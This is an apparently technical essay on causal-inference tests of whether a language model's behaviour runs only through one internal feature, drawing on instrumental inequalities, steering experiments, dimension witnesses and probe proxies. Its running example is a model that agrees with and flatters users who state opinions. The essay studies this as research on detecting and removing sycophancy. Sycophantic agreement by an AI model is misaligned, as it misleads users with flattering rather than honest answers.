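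Suppose the share of prompts with a weak feature and an agreeing model rises from 4% to 28%. That is an increase of 24 points, but at most 20% of prompts can have moved to weak. The model's answer must therefore have changed on at least 4% of all prompts where the feature was weak both times. If 20% did move to weak, only 10% of prompts stayed weak, so the cue directly affected at least 40% of those that stayed. If fewer moved, this minimum is higher. An earlier test by Zhenting Sun uses only the lowest and highest values of the mediator, so it can't detect a violation at the middle level.

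Kwon and Roth prove that their inequalities are sharp. If data satisfy them, some assignment of mediator values and answers to individual prompts satisfies full mediation and the other assumptions and reproduces the data exactly. No other test of the same frequencies could then reject full mediation without further assumptions. But the test can still have little power, because the inequalities allow any pattern of answers if the data are compatible with the cue changing the mediator in every prompt. This happens more easily when the mediator has many values with few prompts at each, and continuous features raise further problems.

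The formula also covers mediators with several parts, because each combination of parts can count as one value. With two features, the hypothesis is that the opinion acts only through the pair. Researchers can assume monotonicity for each feature separately, allow a limited share of defiers, or assume nothing about how the cue changes the features.

Researchers can also allow for crude measurement of the feature. Suppose they assume that activation changes too small to switch the feature on alter the answer in at most 10% of the prompts where the feature stays off. In table B, the answer must change in at least 20% of those prompts, so crude measurement couldn't explain the whole violation. If the feature detector instead makes random errors at a known rate, Kwon and Roth show how to recover the correct frequencies before testing the inequalities, provided that the errors depend only on the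 feature's true state.

### Two experiments on people

Kwon and Roth first apply the test to an experiment in Saudi Arabia, where most men underestimated how many other men supported women working outside the home. The experimenters told a random group of men the true figure. At the end of the session, every man could either sign his wife up for a job-search service or take a gift card. Men who were told the figure signed their wives up more often, and their wives were more likely to apply for jobs over the following months. Kwon and Roth test whether the information increased job applications only by getting more women into the service.

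If so, and if the information never discouraged a man from signing up, the informed group should have had fewer women who applied for jobs without using the service than the uninformed group, but it had more. All 284 men in the analysis had initially underestimated support, which makes monotonicity more plausible. Kwon and Roth estimate that among couples who would not have used the service either way, the information directly affected at least 11% of the wives. The average effect in this group was between 11 and 18 points, about as large as the 12-point effect in the whole sample.

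The other experiment is the trial in Pakistan of cognitive behavioural therapy for new mothers. Seven years later, women who had received the therapy had more control over money and were more likely to work outside the home. The table gives the results for both experiments. The last column shows how large the share of defiers can be before the estimated minimum falls to zero.

| Proposed mediator | p-value | Estimated minimum share directly affected | Defiers tolerated |
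|---|---|---|---|
| Job-search service | 0.02 | 11% of those who would never sign up | 7% |
| Grandmother in the home | 0.02 | 19% of those who would never have one there | 11% |
| Relationship with husband (scored 1 to 5) | 0.03 | 10% of those whose score stays the same | 8% |
| Grandmother and relationship together | 0.65 | 7% of those for whom neither changes | not reported |

In the Saudi case, 7% defiers means that the information put off one man for every three it persuaded. The grandmother result is easier to doubt, because some grandmothers may have moved out once the mother recovered. It also depends on when the researchers checked whether a grandmother was present, since the p-value was 0.19 for grandmothers present one year after the therapy.

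Blackwell and colleagues object that full mediation is often not a very interesting hypothesis, because most effects have several causes and few people would expect one mediator to explain everything. This is a fair criticism of a test that only rejects full mediation. The minimum shares are more useful, since a direct effect on at least 11% of one group is informative even to someone who never believed in full mediation. Full mediation does sometimes matter, though. A government that wanted to publicise the true figures without offering a job-search service would need to know whether the information works by itself. Similarly, a developer who hoped to remove sycophancy by suppressing one feature would need to know whether the opinion can still have an effect without it.

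### The equality test and its extra assumption

In *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms*, Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs instead test the equality from the first section: among cases with the same mediator value, the outcome should not depend on the treatment. They also hold background characteristics fixed, which in the sycophancy example could mean comparing only prompts on the same topic.

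This test needs no monotonicity assumption, and it works with continuous mediators and long lists of background characteristics. It can also detect direct effects that don't violate the inequalities. But a hidden common cause of M and Y can make the test reject full mediation even when it holds. This would happen with the 300 prompts in the first section, although they satisfy the monotone inequalities. Huber and colleagues accept this and treat their test as a joint test of full mediation and the absence of such hidden causes. They argue that researchers need both conditions to measure the size of the effect through the mediator.

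In their simulations with 4,000 observations, the test rejected 84% of the time when a direct effect made up a fifth of the total effect, and 74% of the time when there was no direct effect but a moderately strong hidden common cause. A researcher couldn't tell from a rejection alone which problem was present.

On the same two experiments, the equality test rejected in all four cases. The p-value was 0.004 for the job-search service, 0.011 for the grandmother and 0.022 for the relationship with the husband. For the grandmother and the husband together it was 0.013, compared with 0.65 in Kwon and Roth's inequality test. Perhaps these two do account for the whole effect, but a trait such as resilience improves both a woman's marriage and her finances. Or perhaps the therapy also works in some other way, and the inequalities were too weak to detect it. We can't tell from the data which explanation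 is right, so the equality test's rejection doesn't refute full mediation through the pair.

How much this matters for a neural network depends on what the experimenter has recorded. If the background characteristics include the full text of each prompt, and the model's output isn't random, the equality test becomes the paired test from the previous section. If the logs contain only the topic, many differences between prompts remain hidden, and only a violated inequality would be evidence against the claim that the cue acts only through the feature, regardless of what those differences are.

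## What more can be tested when the feature itself can be set?

The frequencies in table B could refute full mediation only if the experimenter also assumed monotonicity. Setting the feature gives the experimenter another way to test it. With the opinion in the prompt, the feature was on and the model agreed in 50% of prompts, and the feature was on and the model disagreed in another 10%. If the opinion acts only through the feature, the model should respond the same way to those prompts when the experimenter switches the feature on and leaves the opinion out. Switching the feature on in every prompt without the opinion should therefore produce agreement in between 50% and 90% of them.

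Researchers often switch a feature on by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's activations. Suppose the model agrees on only 30% of prompts after steering. This can't happen if the opinion acts only through the feature and steering does nothing except turn the feature on. At least one of those two claims is false, and further checks can help show which.

### Where the limits come from

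Changsung Kang and Jin Tian derived limits of this kind for causal graphs of any size in *Inequality Constraints in Causal Models with Hidden Variables*, which first appeared in 2006. Choose one value for every measured variable. For any set S of these variables, let Q(S) be the probability that the variables in S take their chosen values when an experimenter sets all the other measured variables to theirs. If T is a set that contains S, then

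Σ_{R ⊆ T∖S} (−1)^|R| Q(S ∪ R) ≥ 0.

Here R runs over every subset of the variables that are in T but not in S, including the empty subset. The sum adds Q(S ∪ R) when R has an even number of variables and subtracts it when R has an odd number.

To prove this, hold U fixed. Each measured variable then takes its chosen value with some probability between 0 and 1, given that its causes take theirs. Take this probability for each variable in S, and one minus it for each other variable in T, and multiply them all. No factor is negative, so the product isn't either. Expanding the product and averaging over U gives the sum above.

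There are only two such probabilities, one for the feature and one for the answer. Under full mediation they are a = P(m | z, u) and b = P(y | m, u), which give four possible products.

| Product | Average over U |
|---|---|
| (1 − a)b ≥ 0 | P(y \| do(m)) − P(m, y \| z) ≥ 0 |
| (1 − a)(1 − b) ≥ 0 | 1 − P(m \| z) − P(y \| do(m)) + P(m, y \| z) ≥ 0 |
| a(1 − b) ≥ 0 | P(m \| z) − P(m, y \| z) ≥ 0 |
| ab ≥ 0 | P(m, y \| z) ≥ 0 |

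The last two rows hold for any data. The first gives a lower limit on P(y | do(m)) and the second an upper limit. If Y has two values and y′ is the other one, then P(m | z) − P(m, y | z) = P(m, y′ | z), and the two limits become

P(m, y | z) ≤ P(y | do(m)) ≤ 1 − P(m, y′ | z) for every z.

Pearl's instrumental inequality follows from the lower limit. That limit holds for every cue setting, including the one that makes P(m, y | z) largest, so max_z P(m, y | z) ≤ P(y | do(m)). Summed over the possible answers, the right-hand side is 1, so Σ_y max_z P(m, y | z) ≤ 1. If data violate this inequality, no result of the intervention could satisfy the limits. In table A, for example, P(Y=1 | do(M=0)) would have to be at least 0.5 and at most 0.3.

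### Precise predictions from a responsive feature

For a single cue setting, the upper and lower limits are 1 − P(m | z) apart. This is the share of prompts where the feature doesn't already have the value m, so the model's answers to them after the intervention are unknown. The range is narrower when the cue gives the feature that value more often.

The instrumental inequality has the opposite weakness, because it can't fail if the cue might change the feature in every prompt. Suppose the feature is always off without the opinion and always on with it, and the opinion raises agreement from 20% to 80%. These frequencies can't refute full mediation. But if the feature can be set, full mediation predicts that switching it on without the opinion will produce agreement in 80% of prompts, and that switching it off with the opinion will produce agreement in 20%. Any other result, beyond sampling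 error, means the claim is false or the intervention is faulty.

A trial of a cholesterol treatment in 337 men, analyzed in *Causal Bounds and Instruments* (Ramsahai, 2007), illustrates what setting the feature adds. Nobody in the placebo group received the treatment, and about 61% of the men assigned to the treatment took it.

| | Untreated, no response | Untreated, response | Treated, no response | Treated, response |
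|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to placebo | 0.919 | 0.081 | 0 | 0 |
| Assigned to treatment | 0.315 | 0.073 | 0.139 | 0.473 |

If assignment affects the response only through the treatment, treating everyone would produce a response in between 47.3% and 86.1% of the men, and treating nobody would produce one in exactly 8.1%. The treatment must therefore raise the response rate by between 39 and 78 points. Ramsahai points out that limits on a causal effect can serve as a test only when there is experimental data on that effect. The trial could not supply such data because it randomised what doctors assigned, not what the men took. In an open model, the experimenter can collect this data by setting the feature directly.

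### A faulty intervention or a direct effect?

The limits combine two ideas, and the experimenter can test one of them separately. The first is consistency, which says that setting the feature to the value it already had changes nothing. Take a prompt where, with the cue at z, the feature is m and the answer is y. By consistency, the answer is still y after the experimenter sets the feature to m. Every prompt in the first group is therefore also in the second, so

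P(m, y | z) ≤ P(y | do(m), z).

This argument compares runs with the same cue and allows any direct effects. If the data violate this limit, the intervention is faulty, whether or not full mediation is true.

Full mediation enters when the cue differs. If z′ is the other cue setting, then

P(m, y | z′) ≤ P(y | do(m), z′) = P(y | do(m), z).

The first step again uses consistency. The second assumes full mediation, meaning that once the feature has its value, the cue makes no further difference. A result that satisfies the limits for its own cue but violates those for the other cue is therefore evidence against full mediation.

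For table B, the limits on the agreement rate are as follows.

| Intervention | From the same cue only | From both cues, under full mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Feature on, no opinion | 0.30 to 0.90 | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| Feature on, with opinion | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| Feature off, no opinion | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.50 |
| Feature off, with opinion | 0.18 to 0.78 | 0.18 to 0.50 |

How to interpret a 30% agreement rate after steering depends on whether the prompts included the opinion. If they did, the problem is with the steering. In at least 20% of prompts, the feature was already on and the model would have agreed without steering, but steering stopped it. Perhaps the vector also disturbed something else, or pushed the feature further than any ordinary prompt would. If the prompts did not include the opinion, 30% is just inside the limits for such prompts, and the claim of full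 mediation is the one most likely to be wrong.

The last row matters to a developer who wants to remove sycophancy by suppressing the feature. Suppose that, with the feature suppressed, the model still agrees in 60% of prompts that include the opinion. This is compatible with a sound intervention, but not with full mediation. In 50% of prompts, the feature was off and the model disagreed when the opinion was left out. Under full mediation, the model would also disagree in those prompts when the opinion is included and the feature is suppressed, so it could agree in at most 50%. If the intervention is sound, the opinion therefore has a direct effect in at least 10% of prompts.

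A believer in the mechanism could still blame the intervention. The same-cue limits test steering only on prompts where the feature already had the chosen value, and steering might leave the model's answers unchanged on those prompts but fail on others. When steering without the opinion gives 30% agreement, there is a shortfall on at least 20% of prompts: the model agreed with the opinion present and the feature naturally on, but disagrees after steering without the opinion. On at most 10% of prompts, the feature was already on without the opinion and the model disagreed. So for at least 10% of prompts, the shortfall occurs where steering had to turn the feature on, and the state it produced may differ from the one the opinion produces. An experimenter could test this objection by copying in "on" states from several ordinary prompts and checking whether the shortfall remains.

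The consistency check is also more informative for some interventions than for others. Copying a prompt's own activations back into the same run passes automatically if the network's output isn't random, whereas adding a fixed vector could fail. An experimenter who reads the feature just before overwriting it can test an equality instead of the limit. Among prompts where the feature was already on, steering should not change the agreement rate. This test catches faults that the limit misses, because new agreement on other prompts can no longer offset agreement lost to steering.

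Researchers disagree about whether consistency is an assumption. *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* replies to papers that treat consistency as an assumption ruling out side effects of a treatment, and argues that it is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals. On that view, a failed check shows that adding the experimenter's vector was not do(M=1), rather than that consistency is false. This fits the distinction Jørgensen and colleagues draw between an action in the world and an intervention in a model.

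There are two other possible explanations for a violation. The steering experiment may have used a different mix of prompts from the one that produced the frequencies, in which case the limits don't apply. Or the cue may depend on the hidden common cause, as it could in logs where users choose whether to give an opinion. Miklin, Gachechiladze and colleagues (2021), in *Causal inference with imperfect instrumental variables*, calculate how much dependence would be needed to explain a violation of the instrumental inequality without a direct effect. When each measured variable has two values and the violation has size α, their measure of dependence must be at least 4·P(Z=0)·P(Z=1)·α. In other words, the hidden make-up of the two groups of prompts must differ by at least α. Table A exceeds the limit by 0.2, so at least 20% of the prompts in one group would have to be of kinds that are more common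 there than in the other group. That is quite possible when users choose whether to give an opinion, but not when a fair coin flip assigns the cue across thousands of prompts.

### Setting both the cue and the feature

If the experimenter can set the feature both with and without the opinion, full mediation implies something stronger than any of these limits:

P(y | do(m), z) = P(y | do(m), z′).

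This follows from the definition, since under full mediation Y(0, m) = Y(1, m) for every prompt. Kang and Tian list the equality among the constraints for this graph. Together with consistency, it implies all the cross-cue limits above, but it can fail even when they hold. For table B, suppose that switching the feature on produces agreement in 60% of prompts without the opinion and 80% with it. Both rates are within the limits of 50% and 90%, but they differ by 20 points. If the intervention is sound, then when the feature is switched on, the opinion directly changes the answer in at least 20% of prompts.

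An experimenter with this much control should therefore test the equality first. The limits are more useful when part of the experiment is missing, for example when old logs contain the cue but the steering experiment used only prompts without it. They also provide the same-cue check on the intervention, which the equality doesn't. If a steering vector damaged the model so badly that it never agreed, the agreement rate would be zero under both cues and the model would still pass the equality test.

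The equality can still hold when full mediation is false, because opposite direct effects on different prompts can cancel out. Paired runs would reveal these direct effects.

### What the first set of limits leaves out

Kang and Tian state that their list is incomplete. Even when the cue, feature and answer each take only two values, the list doesn't imply the sharp bounds on P(y | do(m)) that Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl published in 1994.

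Poderini, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *Observational-Interventional Bell Inequalities*, give a complete list for a two-valued feature and answer and any number of cue settings. It contains Kang and Tian's limits and one further kind. Write m̄ for the other value of the feature. Then for any two cue settings z and z′,

P(y | do(m)) ≥ P(y | z′) − P(m, y′ | z) − P(m̄, y | z).

Table C shows a case where the extra limit matters.

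| Table C | Off, disagrees | Off, agrees | On, disagrees | On, agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the opinion | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| With the opinion | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With the opinion, the model agrees in 65% of prompts. In some of these, it might disagree if the experimenter switched the feature on. Under full mediation, the feature must have been off for those prompts in the run with the opinion, and the model must agree on them whenever the feature is off. Without the opinion, each of them must then be either "off, agrees" or "on, disagrees". Those two groups make up only 5% of prompts, so switching the feature on must produce agreement in at least 65% − 5% = 60%. Kang and Tian's lower limit is 50%, so a steering result of 55% would pass their test and fail this one.

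With a two-valued cue, the extra limit improves on theirs only when the data also violate the monotone inequalities from the last section. In table C, adding the opinion raises the share of "off, agrees" prompts from 0.02 to 0.15. If we assume that the opinion never turns the feature off, this rise is enough to reject full mediation without intervening. The extra limit helps when we are unwilling to make that assumption.

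Interventional data also simplify the test when the cue has several versions, such as no opinion, a novice's opinion and an expert's opinion. Recorded frequencies alone require three kinds of inequality, which compare two, three and four cue settings at once. Poderini and colleagues prove that if P(y | do(m)) is also measured, checking every pair of settings is enough. If each pair is compatible with full mediation, a single full-mediation model fits all the settings.

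This work concerns quantum physics, where Bell inequalities limit the correlations that any ordinary hidden common cause can produce, and entangled particles can break those limits. In an experiment with the same causal graph as the sycophancy example and a two-valued cue, entangled particles can never break the instrumental inequality, but they can break the new limit by up to about 0.21. Intervening can therefore reveal a failure of the ordinary causal model that no amount of passive data from this experiment could.

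Earlier physics tests reduced the interventional results to one number, the average causal effect, which is the change in the outcome between do(M=0) and do(M=1). These tests needed detectors that register more than 92% of particles. Poderini and colleagues use the separate probabilities under each intervention instead, and need only about 67%. Interpretability researchers would lose information in the same way if they reported only the size of a steering effect. Suppose the experimenter in table B finds agreement in 30% of prompts with the feature on and 10% with it off. The 20-point difference is compatible with full mediation, which allows anything from 0 to 72 points. But both rates are too low, because full mediation requires 50% to 90% with the feature on and 18% to 50% with it off.

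### Structures that no such experiment can separate

Even perfect control over the measured variables leaves some causal graphs indistinguishable. Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2024), in *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables*, work out which ones. In the most informative experiments they consider, the experimenter records each variable's natural value and then sets it to a chosen value before it affects anything else. In a drug trial, this would mean asking patients whether they would take the drug and then assigning it at random.

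Each graph can be simplified in two steps. The first replaces the arrows into each hidden variable with arrows from its causes straight to its effects. The second deletes any hidden common cause whose effects all share another hidden common cause. Two graphs that simplify to the same graph can produce exactly the same data in every such experiment. If the simplified graphs differ, at least one of the original graphs can produce data that the other can't.

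Suppose the opinion bypasses the measured feature through a second feature that nobody has found. After the first step, this graph has an arrow straight from Z to Y, just as it would if there were no second feature and the opinion affected the answer directly. So no experiment on Z, M and Y can distinguish the two graphs. Refuting full mediation shows that another route exists, but the researcher has to measure something else to identify it.

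These experiments also cannot rule out the graph with a direct effect in favour of the full-mediation graph. The graph with a direct effect can produce any data that the full-mediation graph can, because its direct effect can be zero.

Weaker experiments can separate just as many graphs. Ansanelli and colleagues prove that it is enough either to observe or to set each variable, provided that the experimenter tries every combination and compares the results. Each variable need only be set to one of its values. They give the example of researchers who may ask people to stop smoking but not to start. A researcher who can switch a feature off but cannot reliably switch it on is in a similar position. Passive observation alone separates far fewer graphs. With two variables in a fixed order, there are four possible structures: an arrow, a hidden common cause, both or neither. Passive data can separate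 only "neither" from the other three. Inequalities can help to separate more of the larger graphs, but *The Observational Partial Order of Causal Structures with Latent Variables* (2025) notes that such inequalities are hard to find.

The theorem assumes that the variables have a fixed order in time, which the order of computation provides within a single pass through a network. It doesn't cover edge interventions, which send different values of one variable to different places downstream, though Ansanelli and colleagues expect the same result to hold for them. Their experiments also don't include running the same prompt under both cues. A network researcher can do this, and can sometimes learn more about individual prompts that way than from any of these experiments.

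## Can a mediator be ruled out if nobody has located it?

Every test so far has required someone to read the feature or set it. When nobody can do either, a claim about the feature is still testable if it limits how many states the feature has, because a feature with two states can't distinguish four different requests.

### The guessing bound

Suppose an experimenter adds a request to each prompt to reply in French, German, Spanish or Italian, chosen at random, and the model uses the requested language 90% of the time. Someone proposes that a single on/off feature that nobody has located yet carries the request to the reply.

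If the proposal is true, the request can affect the language of the reply only by turning the feature on or off. Running one prompt with all four requests can therefore produce replies in at most two languages, so the model gets at most two of the four right. Which two may vary from prompt to prompt, because a hidden common cause can affect both the feature and the reply, but the limit is the same for every prompt. The average success rate can't exceed 50%, so a rate of 90% refutes the proposal.

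If a mediator with k states carries all the information about which of n equally likely inputs the model received, the output can identify the input at most k/n of the time. *Certifying the Classical Simulation Cost of a Quantum Channel* (Doolittle and Chitambar, 2021) proves this for a sender who sends a receiver one of k messages, even if the two share any amount of random data. The shared data corresponds to the hidden common cause.

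The bound also follows from Pearl's instrumental inequality, which says that Σ_y max_z P(m, y | z) ≤ 1 for each state m of the mediator. Adding this up over all k states gives a total of at most k. For each y, max_z P(y | z) is no larger than Σ_m max_z P(m, y | z), so

Σ_y max_z P(y | z) ≤ k.

The left-hand side no longer contains the mediator, so the experimenter can measure that side. In the language example it is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, so the mediator must have at least four states, which rules out a three-state feature too.

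Doolittle and Chitambar also allow for an output that means "don't know", such as a reply in English asking which language the user wants. Suppose the model scores one point for the right language and a third of a point for asking. With four languages and a two-state mediator, its average score still can't exceed one half, because on any prompt where the model sometimes asks, one of the two states has to produce the question, and only one is left to produce a right answer. A model that gets the language right 40% of the time and asks the other 60% scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which refutes the two-state mediator even though 40% alone would not.

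If the output isn't random, an experimenter who can rerun prompts doesn't need averages. One prompt on which the model gets three of the four languages right is enough to rule out a two-state mediator. The inequality is useful when such reruns aren't available.

### Counting in bits

A second version of the limit uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of the mediator is H(M) = −Σ_m P(m) log₂ P(m). It is 1 bit for a feature that is on half the time, and at most log₂ k for any feature with k states. The mutual information I(Z:Y) is the number of bits by which learning the output reduces uncertainty about the input, on average. If Z is randomised and acts on Y only through M, then

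I(Z:Y) ≤ H(M) ≤ log₂ k.

In the language example, if the errors are spread evenly over the three wrong languages, the mutual information is about 1.37 bits, which is more than the 1 bit an on/off feature can carry.

The entropy limit is weaker here. Since 2^1.37 is about 2.6, it implies only that the mediator has at least three states, while the guessing bound implied at least four. For a two-state mediator, a model with accuracy between 50% and about 81% would violate the guessing bound but satisfy the entropy limit.

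Entropy has the advantage of extending easily to larger graphs. *Entropic Inequality Constraints from e-separation Relations in Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Finkelstein, Zjawin and colleagues, 2021) proves a general theorem of this kind, which relies on the difference between holding a variable fixed and deleting it.

Holding the feature fixed doesn't make the opinion and the answer independent, even under full mediation, as the 300 prompts in the first section showed. But if we delete M from the causal graph, along with every arrow into or out of it, nothing connects Z to Y any more. Z and Y are then e-separated after deletion of M. More generally, A and B are e-separated by C after deletion of D if, once we erase D and its arrows, conditioning on C blocks every remaining path between A and B. (Each letter can stand for a set of variables.)

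The theorem says that whenever this holds and D takes discrete values, I(A:B | C, D) ≤ H(D). If D also has no effect on A or C, a stronger limit applies: I(A : B, D | C) ≤ H(D | C). For the graph with Z, M, Y and U, this becomes I(Z : Y, M) ≤ H(M), and the proof is short. Adding U to the right of the colon can only increase the information, and the total then splits into three parts:

I(Z : Y, M) ≤ I(Z:U) + I(Z:M | U) + I(Z:Y | M, U).

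The first part is zero because the experimenter randomises Z, and the last is zero under full mediation. The middle part can't exceed H(M). Dropping M from the left-hand side gives the limit for an unmeasured mediator.

When M has been measured, the entropy limit is a poor substitute for the instrumental inequality. Table A violated the instrumental inequality by a wide margin, but the entropy test would miss this. When half of the prompts include the opinion, I(Z : Y, M) in that table is only 0.33 bits, which is below the H(M) of 0.88 bits.

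The theorem is more useful for graphs where simpler tests fail. Finkelstein and colleagues give two graphs over five measured variables that imply the same equalities, but only one includes a direct effect of an early variable on a later one. Their entropy limits differ, so some data that satisfy every equality could still refute the graph without the direct effect.

They also use the limit to measure how much information a direct effect must carry. If researchers found an on/off feature that carries part of the language request, it could account for at most 1 of the 1.37 bits, so some other route would have to carry at least 0.37. This kind of influence may not show up in an average effect. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 or 2, equally often, without treatment and always 1 with it. The average effect is zero, but the treatment changes every subject's outcome, and any mediator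 of that change must carry a full bit.

### Three openings and two questions

A single yes/no question can never rule out a two-state mediator, because the mediator could have one state for each answer, but asking two different yes/no questions about the same prompt can rule it out.

The method comes from physics, where a dimension witness is an inequality that tests how many states an unseen system has. In *Device-independent tests of classical and quantum dimensions*, Gallego, Brunner and colleagues (2010) imagine two sealed boxes. The first has a button for each way of preparing a particle, which it sends to the second. The second has a button for each measurement it can make, and displays a result. The experimenter sees only the buttons and the results. In *Detection Efficiency Bounds in (Semi-)Device-Independent Scenarios*, Sarubi, Zamora and colleagues (2026) draw this as a causal graph.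 The preparation affects the result only through a hidden message, the choice of measurement affects the result directly, and a hidden common cause may influence both the message and the result.

The smallest useful case has three preparations and two measurements. Let E_xy be the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no" for preparation x and measurement y. If the message has two states,

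E₁₁ + E₁₂ + E₂₁ − E₂₂ − E₃₁ ≤ 3.

With three states, the sum can reach 5, which is the most that any data could give.

For a language model, the preparations could be three openings: an expert's wrong opinion, a novice's wrong opinion and no opinion. The experimenter then asks one of two questions at random, either whether the user's answer is right or whether the user has a good grasp of the subject. The hypothesis is that a single on/off "defer to the user" state carries everything that the opening does to either answer. In terms of the rates at which the model says yes, the limit becomes

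P(expert, right) + P(expert, grasp) + P(novice, right) − P(novice, grasp) − P(none, right) ≤ 2.

For a given prompt, there are three openings but only two states, so at least two of the openings must produce the same state and therefore the same answers.

- If the expert's and the novice's openings match, the two "grasp" terms cancel.
- If the expert's opening matches no opinion, the first and last terms cancel.
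- If the novice's opening matches no opinion, the third and last terms cancel.

In each case, what remains can't be more than 2, and averaging over prompts doesn't change that.

Suppose the model nearly always defers to experts on both questions, but accepts a novice's answer without praising the novice's grasp of the subject. If the three rates with a plus sign are 0.9 and the two with a minus sign are 0.1, the sum is 2.5, so one on/off state can't explain both agreement and flattery in this model.

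The hypothesis must include the assumption that the opening determines the feature's state before the model reads the question. In a model that reads from left to right, activations computed over the opening can't depend on later words. But if the feature can change state while the model reads the question, the argument about matching openings fails.

More openings and questions allow tests of mediators with more states. For four openings and three questions, Gallego and colleagues give a similar sum, whose limit is 5 for a mediator with two states, 7 for three and 9 for four. Sarubi and colleagues describe another design, which puts two independent yes/no facts in the opening and then asks about one of them. If the mediator has only two states, average accuracy can't exceed 75%.

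Counting bits is easier for longer lists of facts. *Quantum prepare-and-measure scenarios* (2026) explains that if the facts are independent, the total information in the answers to the separate questions cannot exceed the entropy of the message. If a prompt contains ten such facts and the model answers questions about each with 80% accuracy, each answer carries about 0.28 bits. The total is about 2.8 bits, so the mediator needs at least seven states.

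### What the hidden common cause changes

Physicists call the hidden common cause shared randomness, and they often allow for it because they don't want to make assumptions about how the devices work. *Device-Independent Tests of Entropy* (2015) derives entropy limits that are the same with or without it. Shared randomness makes a large difference in more detailed tests.

Without shared randomness, a two-state mediator implies an equality. Changing the opening can only change how often the feature is on, and each question's "yes" rate changes in proportion. If a novice's opinion raises the "yes" rates on two questions by 20 and 10 points, an expert's opinion that raises the first by 40 must raise the second by 20. *Certifying the dimension of classical and quantum systems in a prepare-and-measure scenario* (Bowles, Quintino and Brunner, 2013) expresses this as a determinant that must be zero,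 and shows that the determinant can reach 1 when the boxes share randomness.

This could mislead an interpretability researcher. For example, in half of all prompts the feature might come on only for novices and affect only the first answer, while in the other half it might come on only for experts and affect only the second. A novice's opinion would then change the rate of the first answer, and an expert's would change the rate of the second. The proportions wouldn't match, even though an on/off feature carries the whole effect. The inequality with three openings allows for this case, so it doesn't reject the claim.

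Shared randomness can also let a small mediator produce behavior that it couldn't produce otherwise. Suppose the prompt names one of four languages to avoid, and the model always replies in one of the other three, choosing each equally often. Without a hidden common cause, an on/off feature can't produce this pattern, because each state can exclude only one language if the other three must all remain possible. But prompts might come in three equally common types, each splitting the languages into two pairs differently. The feature then needs to record only which pair contains the forbidden language, and the model picks from the other pair. *The communication power of a noisy qubit* (2024) proves that one bit can reproduce this pattern only with shared randomness, and that doing so takes at least three equally likely strategies.

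*Zero-error channel capacity and simulation assisted by non-local correlations* (2010) gives the exact rule for a single output. With shared randomness, a k-state mediator can produce any mixture of patterns that each use at most k different outputs, and nothing else. The observed frequencies therefore refute such a mediator if and only if they fall outside that set.

### Mediators with enough states

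A mediator with as many states as there are inputs could copy the input, so none of these tests can refute it, whatever the model does. The original sycophancy experiment therefore could not rule out an unlocated on/off feature, because it had only two inputs, with one opinion either present or absent.

The number of states also grows quickly. *Restricted Hidden Cardinality Constraints in Causal Models* (Zjawin, Wolfe and Spekkens, 2021) notes that when several hidden variables together connect two measured ones, their numbers of states multiply. Ten on/off features have 1,024 joint states. Even one on/off feature can have many states if its value can change at each word of a reply, since 20 words allow about a million on/off sequences. A real-valued activation has no fixed number of states.

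The tests are therefore best suited to claims that a single switch, read at a single point, controls a behaviour. Experimenters can extend them by using more inputs. If the model could reply in any of 100 languages and got 90% of requests right, the mediator would need at least 90 states, which would require seven on/off features. That would refute a claim that six such features are enough, even if nobody had located any of them. But someone defending the claim could add a seventh feature, or say that the features have several levels instead of two, and the same data would not count against the revised claim.

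### Noisy readings of the mediator

Researchers may have an imperfect measurement of a feature, called a proxy. A common example is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a feature from a model's activations. Ghassami, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* how one proxy can narrow the range of possible values for the direct and indirect effects.

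Suppose a probe fires on 40% of prompts without the user's opinion and 60% with it, and the model agrees with the opinion 60% of the time when it is present. We want to know how often the model would agree if the opinion were present but the feature stayed as it would be without it. That change would make a firing probe two-thirds as common and a silent one 1.5 times as common. Under the paper's assumptions, the agreement rate would change by a factor between these two, so it would be between 40% and 90%. Under full mediation, this hypothetical rate must equal the agreement rate without the opinion. If the rate without the opinion is 30%, the opinion has an average natural direct effect of at least 10 percentage points.

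The assumptions are demanding. The feature and the answer must have no hidden common cause, whereas the earlier inequalities allowed one. In each state of the feature, the probe must be wrong equally often with and without the opinion. It must also be possible to give each probe reading a nonnegative score so that the average score in each state equals the agreement rate in that state.

A noisy probe can easily break this last condition. If the probe is right 80% of the time in both states, no such scores exist when one state's agreement rate is more than four times the other's. Suppose the model agrees 90% of the time with the feature on and 10% with it off, and the opinion raises the share of prompts with the feature on from one-third to two-thirds. The probe then fires on 40% of prompts without the opinion and 60% with it, as before. Agreement rises from 37% to 63%, but the formula gives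 a lower limit of 42% for agreement without the opinion, so the test would wrongly reject full mediation.

With two proxies, researchers can sometimes calculate the effects exactly. Ghassami, Yang and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Causal Inference with Hidden Mediators* for cases where the proxies' errors are unrelated once the mediator's state is known, and where the proxies vary enough to reflect every difference in the mediator. They too assume that the mediator and the outcome have no hidden common cause. Two probes on the same network may well fail on the same unusual prompts, so researchers would need to check whether the errors are unrelated on cases where the feature's state is known.

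### Did the opinion cause this particular answer?

An unread mediator can also help explain a single event. Suppose a user gave an opinion in a logged conversation, the model agreed, and nobody can rerun the conversation. Experiments on similar prompts show that stating the opinion raises the rate of agreement from one-third to two-thirds. So for at least half of the prompts where the model agrees when the user states the opinion, and possibly all of them, it would have disagreed otherwise. The probability that the opinion caused this answer is therefore between 50% and 100%.

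*Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) shows that knowing how a complete mediator usually behaves, but not its state in the case at hand, leaves the lower limit unchanged and usually reduces the upper limit. For example, suppose the feature is always on with the opinion and on half the time without it. Suppose also that the model agrees in two-thirds of prompts with the feature on and never with it off. The opinion can then never prevent agreement, and the probability that it caused this answer is exactly 50%.

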